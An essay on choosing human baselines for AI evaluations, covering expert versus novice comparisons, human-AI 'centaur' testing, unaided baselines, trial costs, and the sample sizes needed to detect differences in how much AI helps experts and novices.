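A claim that AI speeds up experts needs a measure of time, and the experts' scores of 70 and 80 measure only quality. METR's trial suits this claim better because it measured how long programmers took to do their own tasks with and without AI. Such a trial could find that AI saves experts time even if it would fail every task by itself, or slows them down even if it would do well alone.

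"Ordinary users" could mean all adults or the customers of one product, so evaluators should say which. They should compare the AI with whatever those people would otherwise use, as the Oxford medical trial did with search engines. The models in that trial did much better alone than when members of the public used them, so a standalone score would have been a poor guide to the help patients could expect.

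### Should experts be the default?

Some evaluators treat experts as the natural comparison for demanding tasks. Laypeople often score so close to chance on specialist tests that beating them proves little. On GPQA, even people with PhDs in other fields scored that close to chance.

An expert baseline is also useful when the model scores below it. If a model does much worse than virologists on written virology questions, it probably can't help a novice as much as a virologist could. According to METR, companies relied on such results until recently to help rule out biological risks. Then OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. After results like that, companies could no longer use the comparison to help rule out the risks, but the results didn't show that novices with AI had become dangerous. The laboratory trial of 153 novices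 later found that AI had no significant effect on completing the core tasks.

Others argue that the baseline should come from the population the claim is about. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) is about how close AI systems come to human abilities in general, so experts in one field would be the wrong comparison. It proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. It requires this schooling because many of the abilities that matter in real life develop through formal education.

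*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) goes further and treats the whole world population as the ideal reference. It acknowledges that this population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so AI could reach "human level" more easily than if it were compared with healthy, educated adults. Large countries such as India and China could also dominate the average. The paper proposes using the world population to fix a scale for each ability, then placing AI systems and particular groups of people on it. Students, for example, might be above the world average on one ability and below it on another.

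These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a claim about general intelligence needs a broad sample and a claim about surgery needs surgeons. The remaining disagreement is over which baseline to use when evaluators don't know how others will use the results, as with most public tests. For a specialist test, I think experts are the better default, as long as evaluators report which experts they used. Adding a small group of novices would show whether the test requires expertise. If novices score nearly as well as the experts, an AI system's beating the experts is weaker evidence of specialist skill.

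### Should the people in the baseline have AI?

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. They argue that testing AI without people pushes developers towards replacing workers instead of helping them. Joint tests can also directly measure whether a model is helpful and understandable, and they can be harder and more realistic than existing tests.

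Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes the idea with a formula from economics:

Y = f(K, L)

Y is the score the person and the AI get together, K is the computing budget, and L is the person's time in minutes. Setting K to zero gives the score for the person alone, and setting L to zero gives the score for the AI alone. The invented experts score 70 alone, the AI scores 75 alone, and together they score 80.

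The formula also covers the value of adding a little more of either input. Suppose another half hour of the expert's time would raise the joint score from 80 to 81, while spending the same money on computing would raise it to 84. Computing would then be the better purchase. Scoring the AI and the expert separately would not show this.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case. It cites earlier research in which maximizing an AI's standalone accuracy could make the human-AI team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when a more complex model would be wrong.

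They would keep standalone tests to answer a different question. A self-driving car, for example, needs thorough testing by itself even though it will share the road with human drivers. They propose cheap standalone tests for screening basic abilities, simulated users for quick experiments, and real participants for systems that are close to release. Simulated users can't replace real participants because current simulations probably underrepresent people's biases, tiredness and variety.

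*CentaurEval* (2025) shows that such a test is feasible, at least in programming. It compared people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Of the 15 best performers, 12 said they had relied on the AI for strategy, and experts who examined the logs confirmed that strong participants had worked out better approaches together with the AI.

The argument about incentives concerns what developers should build, and accepting or rejecting it does not change what a given score means. An assisted baseline is clearly right for a claim about people who use AI. It is less suited to a claim about replacing people, because when the model is far better than its users and they follow its advice, as a sensible chess player would with an engine, the assisted score is mostly the model's own. Comparing a new model with experts who use last year's model may then amount to comparing two models. Evaluators who use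 an assisted baseline should therefore name the model people used and report the score it got on its own.

### Is work without AI still normal?

A baseline without AI is meant to show how people would work if the AI didn't exist. That gets harder to defend as AI becomes part of ordinary work, and METR has already found that many developers no longer want to work without it. "Without AI" also needs a definition, since programmers had autocomplete long before GitHub Copilot, as one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted. Some trials give the comparison group basic internet search, while others provide different software or access to human experts, so the same AI could seem very useful in one trial and barely useful in another.

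Updating the baseline to match current practice creates a different problem, because it can hide gradual gains. Another interviewee compared this to a frog in slowly heated water. Suppose experts score 70 without AI, and 75, 80 and 85 with three successive models. If evaluators compare each model only with the one before, they will report three gains of 5 points, and nobody may notice that AI has raised experts' scores by 15.

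The best solution is to collect both baselines where possible. The unaided score provides a fixed point for measuring long-term change, and the score with current tools shows what a new model would add today. Evaluators also have to make sure that unaided participants don't use AI. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that people in a drug trial who don't get the drug probably can't get it elsewhere, but anyone can open a chatbot. Suggested remedies include restricted laptops and an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to having used AI without losing their pay, so that researchers can exclude their data.

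### How much does cost matter?

Running a trial with people is expensive, and so is writing a good test. METR compares the $1.9 million cost of the laboratory trial with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The big difference is that evaluators can run an existing test on a new model within days, whereas a new trial needs new participants. Four frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running.

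METR therefore suggests running detailed trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies run on every model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* similarly recommends using large trials to develop tests that are easier to repeat. This approach makes sense as long as test scores relate to real performance in a fairly stable way between trials. It also assumes that companies can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do once anyone can download the model.

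The shortage of experts is harder to solve with money. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied AI in legal work but recruited law students, because practising lawyers cost too much. That is reasonable if the study's claim is about law students. They know some law but have little experience with clients or courts, so they may be worse than lawyers at noticing when the AI's advice wouldn't work in practice.

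When evaluators can recruit only a few experts in the relevant field, a small sample of those experts is usually better than a larger one filled out with people from neighbouring fields. For a claim about cardiologists, an imprecise estimate from ten cardiologists is more useful than a precise one from a hundred doctors in other specialties, because the larger sample measures how a different group performs.

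### What does research on expertise support?

Research on expertise has found that credentials and reputation are poor predictors of which professionals will be accurate, so evaluators have good reason to screen people by performance instead of by CV. The screening questions should be separate from those in the main test. If evaluators select people who did well on the main test, they will include some who were merely lucky, and the baseline will be too high.

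The evidence also supports comparing AI with people whose specialism closely matches the task. Chess masters remember real positions far better than random ones, and even skilled programmers are much slower on unfamiliar code. A "biology expert" who has never worked with viruses may do little better than a novice on a virology test.

Evaluators should measure practice with AI separately from knowledge of the field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring both before deciding who gets AI. To measure practice with AI, evaluators could give everyone a short task with an AI tool in a field that none of them know. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that someone who has never used generative AI might gain little from it at first, but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it.

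Choosing skilled people by their scores with AI can select those who are weaker without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game scored by how many of 64 discs they held at the end. Those with AI help averaged 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it, but they had no reliable advantage in later rounds without help. Those who scored higher with AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31). Perhaps the people who relied most on the AI learned least from the first round, or weaker players relied on it more.

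None of this justifies assuming that experts use AI best. Experts are skilled at their field's tasks, and working with a chatbot may be a different task. An evaluator who wants to know the best that a person can do with AI should test several kinds of people, such as specialists, people from neighbouring fields, and skilled AI users who know the basics of the subject. Testing only specialists would not show whether another group would have done better.

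### How could researchers compare experts and novices fairly?

A fair test would give experts and novices the same tasks and randomly assign half of each group to use AI. The researchers would also test the model alone.

The researchers would first give everyone a short test of the subject without AI, to check that the experts are good at it and the novices aren't. They would also measure everyone's skill with AI, pair people of similar skill within each group, and randomly give the model to one person in each pair. Without the pairing, the experts with AI might by chance include most of the frequent chatbot users.

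All four groups would get the same time limit, reference works and bonus for good answers. *Principles and Guidelines* also calls for the same screen layout, with the AI features switched off for people without AI. Otherwise, some of the apparent benefit of AI could come from better-designed software. The graders shouldn't know who had AI.

The model's version should stay fixed throughout a study. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model refused more requests after an update. If that happens halfway through, people who start late are effectively using a different tool.

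To test the model alone, the researchers would give it each question several times, including at least once with only the question pasted in. This would show whether novices could have done better by copying the question and handing in the model's answer.

The difference between the two groups' gains is called the interaction:

interaction = (experts with AI − experts without AI) − (novices with AI − novices without AI)

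With the invented scores, this is

(80 − 70) − (60 − 20) = −30

A positive interaction means that experts gain more from AI than novices do, and a negative one means the reverse. The interaction doesn't show who performs better with AI, and here experts are still 20 points ahead. Researchers should decide before they see the data whether to measure gains in points or as a share of the points each group could still gain, because the choice can change the result.

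Researchers can randomly assign access to AI, but not expertise. If experts gain more from AI, the reason may be their domain knowledge, their general education or their greater motivation. Measuring participants' skill with AI beforehand at least lets researchers check whether that skill explains the difference.

*Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) reports a trial that came close to this design. It compared statisticians and non-statisticians with and without PowerGPT, an AI tool that helps researchers choose a statistical test and work out how many participants they need. Without the tool, non-statisticians did significantly worse than statisticians. The tool improved both groups' results and largely closed the gap. With it, statisticians chose the right test 94.9% of the time and calculated the right sample size 93.7% of the time. That left them little room to improve,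 so a ceiling effect may explain part of the narrowing. A general chatbot may also do less to close the gap than a tool designed for this task.

### Why does comparing gains take so many people?

Every average in the experiment has some random error, and the interaction combines the errors of four averages. The gain of a single group combines only two. If each of the four groups has n people and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors are

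one group's gain: √(σ²/n + σ²/n) = σ × √(2/n)

interaction: √(σ²/n + σ²/n + σ²/n + σ²/n) = σ × √(4/n)

With 50 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 4 points for one group's gain and about 5.7 for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 4 points would take 100 people per group, or 400 in total, whereas measuring the gain of experts alone to the same precision takes only 100.

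This table gives the approximate number of people needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, again assuming a standard deviation of 20 points.

| True size of the effect | People needed to detect one group's gain | People needed to detect a difference in gains |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 14 | 56 |
| 20 points | 32 | 128 |
| 10 points | 126 | 504 |
| 5 points | 502 | 2,008 |

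Detecting a difference in gains takes four times as many people as detecting one group's gain of the same size, and the difference is often smaller than the gain itself. If experts gain 10 points and novices gain 15, the difference is only 5 points, and detecting it takes about 2,000 people, 16 times as many as detecting the experts' gain of 10.

The statistician Andrew Gelman explains this factor of 16 in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The factor applies when the interaction is half the size of the average effect. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect then has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If it finds a significant interaction, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large. Large interactions are much easier to find. In the invented example, the difference of 30 points is larger than the average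 gain of 25, so 56 people would be enough.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives a similar rule for testing whether an effect disappears in a second group. If 100 people were enough to find the original effect, testing whether it disappears takes at least 400, and detecting a 70% reduction takes 800.

*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026), a simulation of software teams that adopt AI, shows the same problem. With about 48 teams, researchers had an 89% chance of detecting AI's effect of about 4 percentage points on how often software updates failed. Their chance of detecting whether that effect depended on how capable the team was reached only 61% with 192 teams and 91% with 384.

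Most trials with AI are much smaller than this. The ones that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With 110 people split evenly into four groups and the same standard deviation of 20, researchers could reliably detect a difference in gains only if it were about 21 points or more. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter standard of evidence for new claims about AI (p < 0.005), which would require about 70% more people. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* found the same difficulty in psychology, where the median study in a sample of 159 recent ones had only an 18% chance of detecting an interaction of typical size.

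To find out whether AI helps novices more than experts, researchers should test the difference between the two groups' gains directly. Suppose novices gain 12 points and experts gain 8, each with a standard error of 5. Only the novices' gain is statistically significant, but the gains differ by only 4 points, with a standard error of about 7, so the study isn't good evidence that either group gains more. Concluding from such results that AI helps novices but not experts is a common mistake with small studies.

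Novices are cheaper to recruit, but adding more of them improves precision only to a limit. With 20 people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the interaction is about 8.9 points. Even an unlimited number of novices would reduce it only to 6.3, because the uncertainty about the experts would remain.

A better way to save money is a crossover design, in which each person works both with and without AI, as suggested for trials with biologists. In the simulations in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, comparing people with themselves in this way raised the chance of detecting an interaction by 75% without adding participants.
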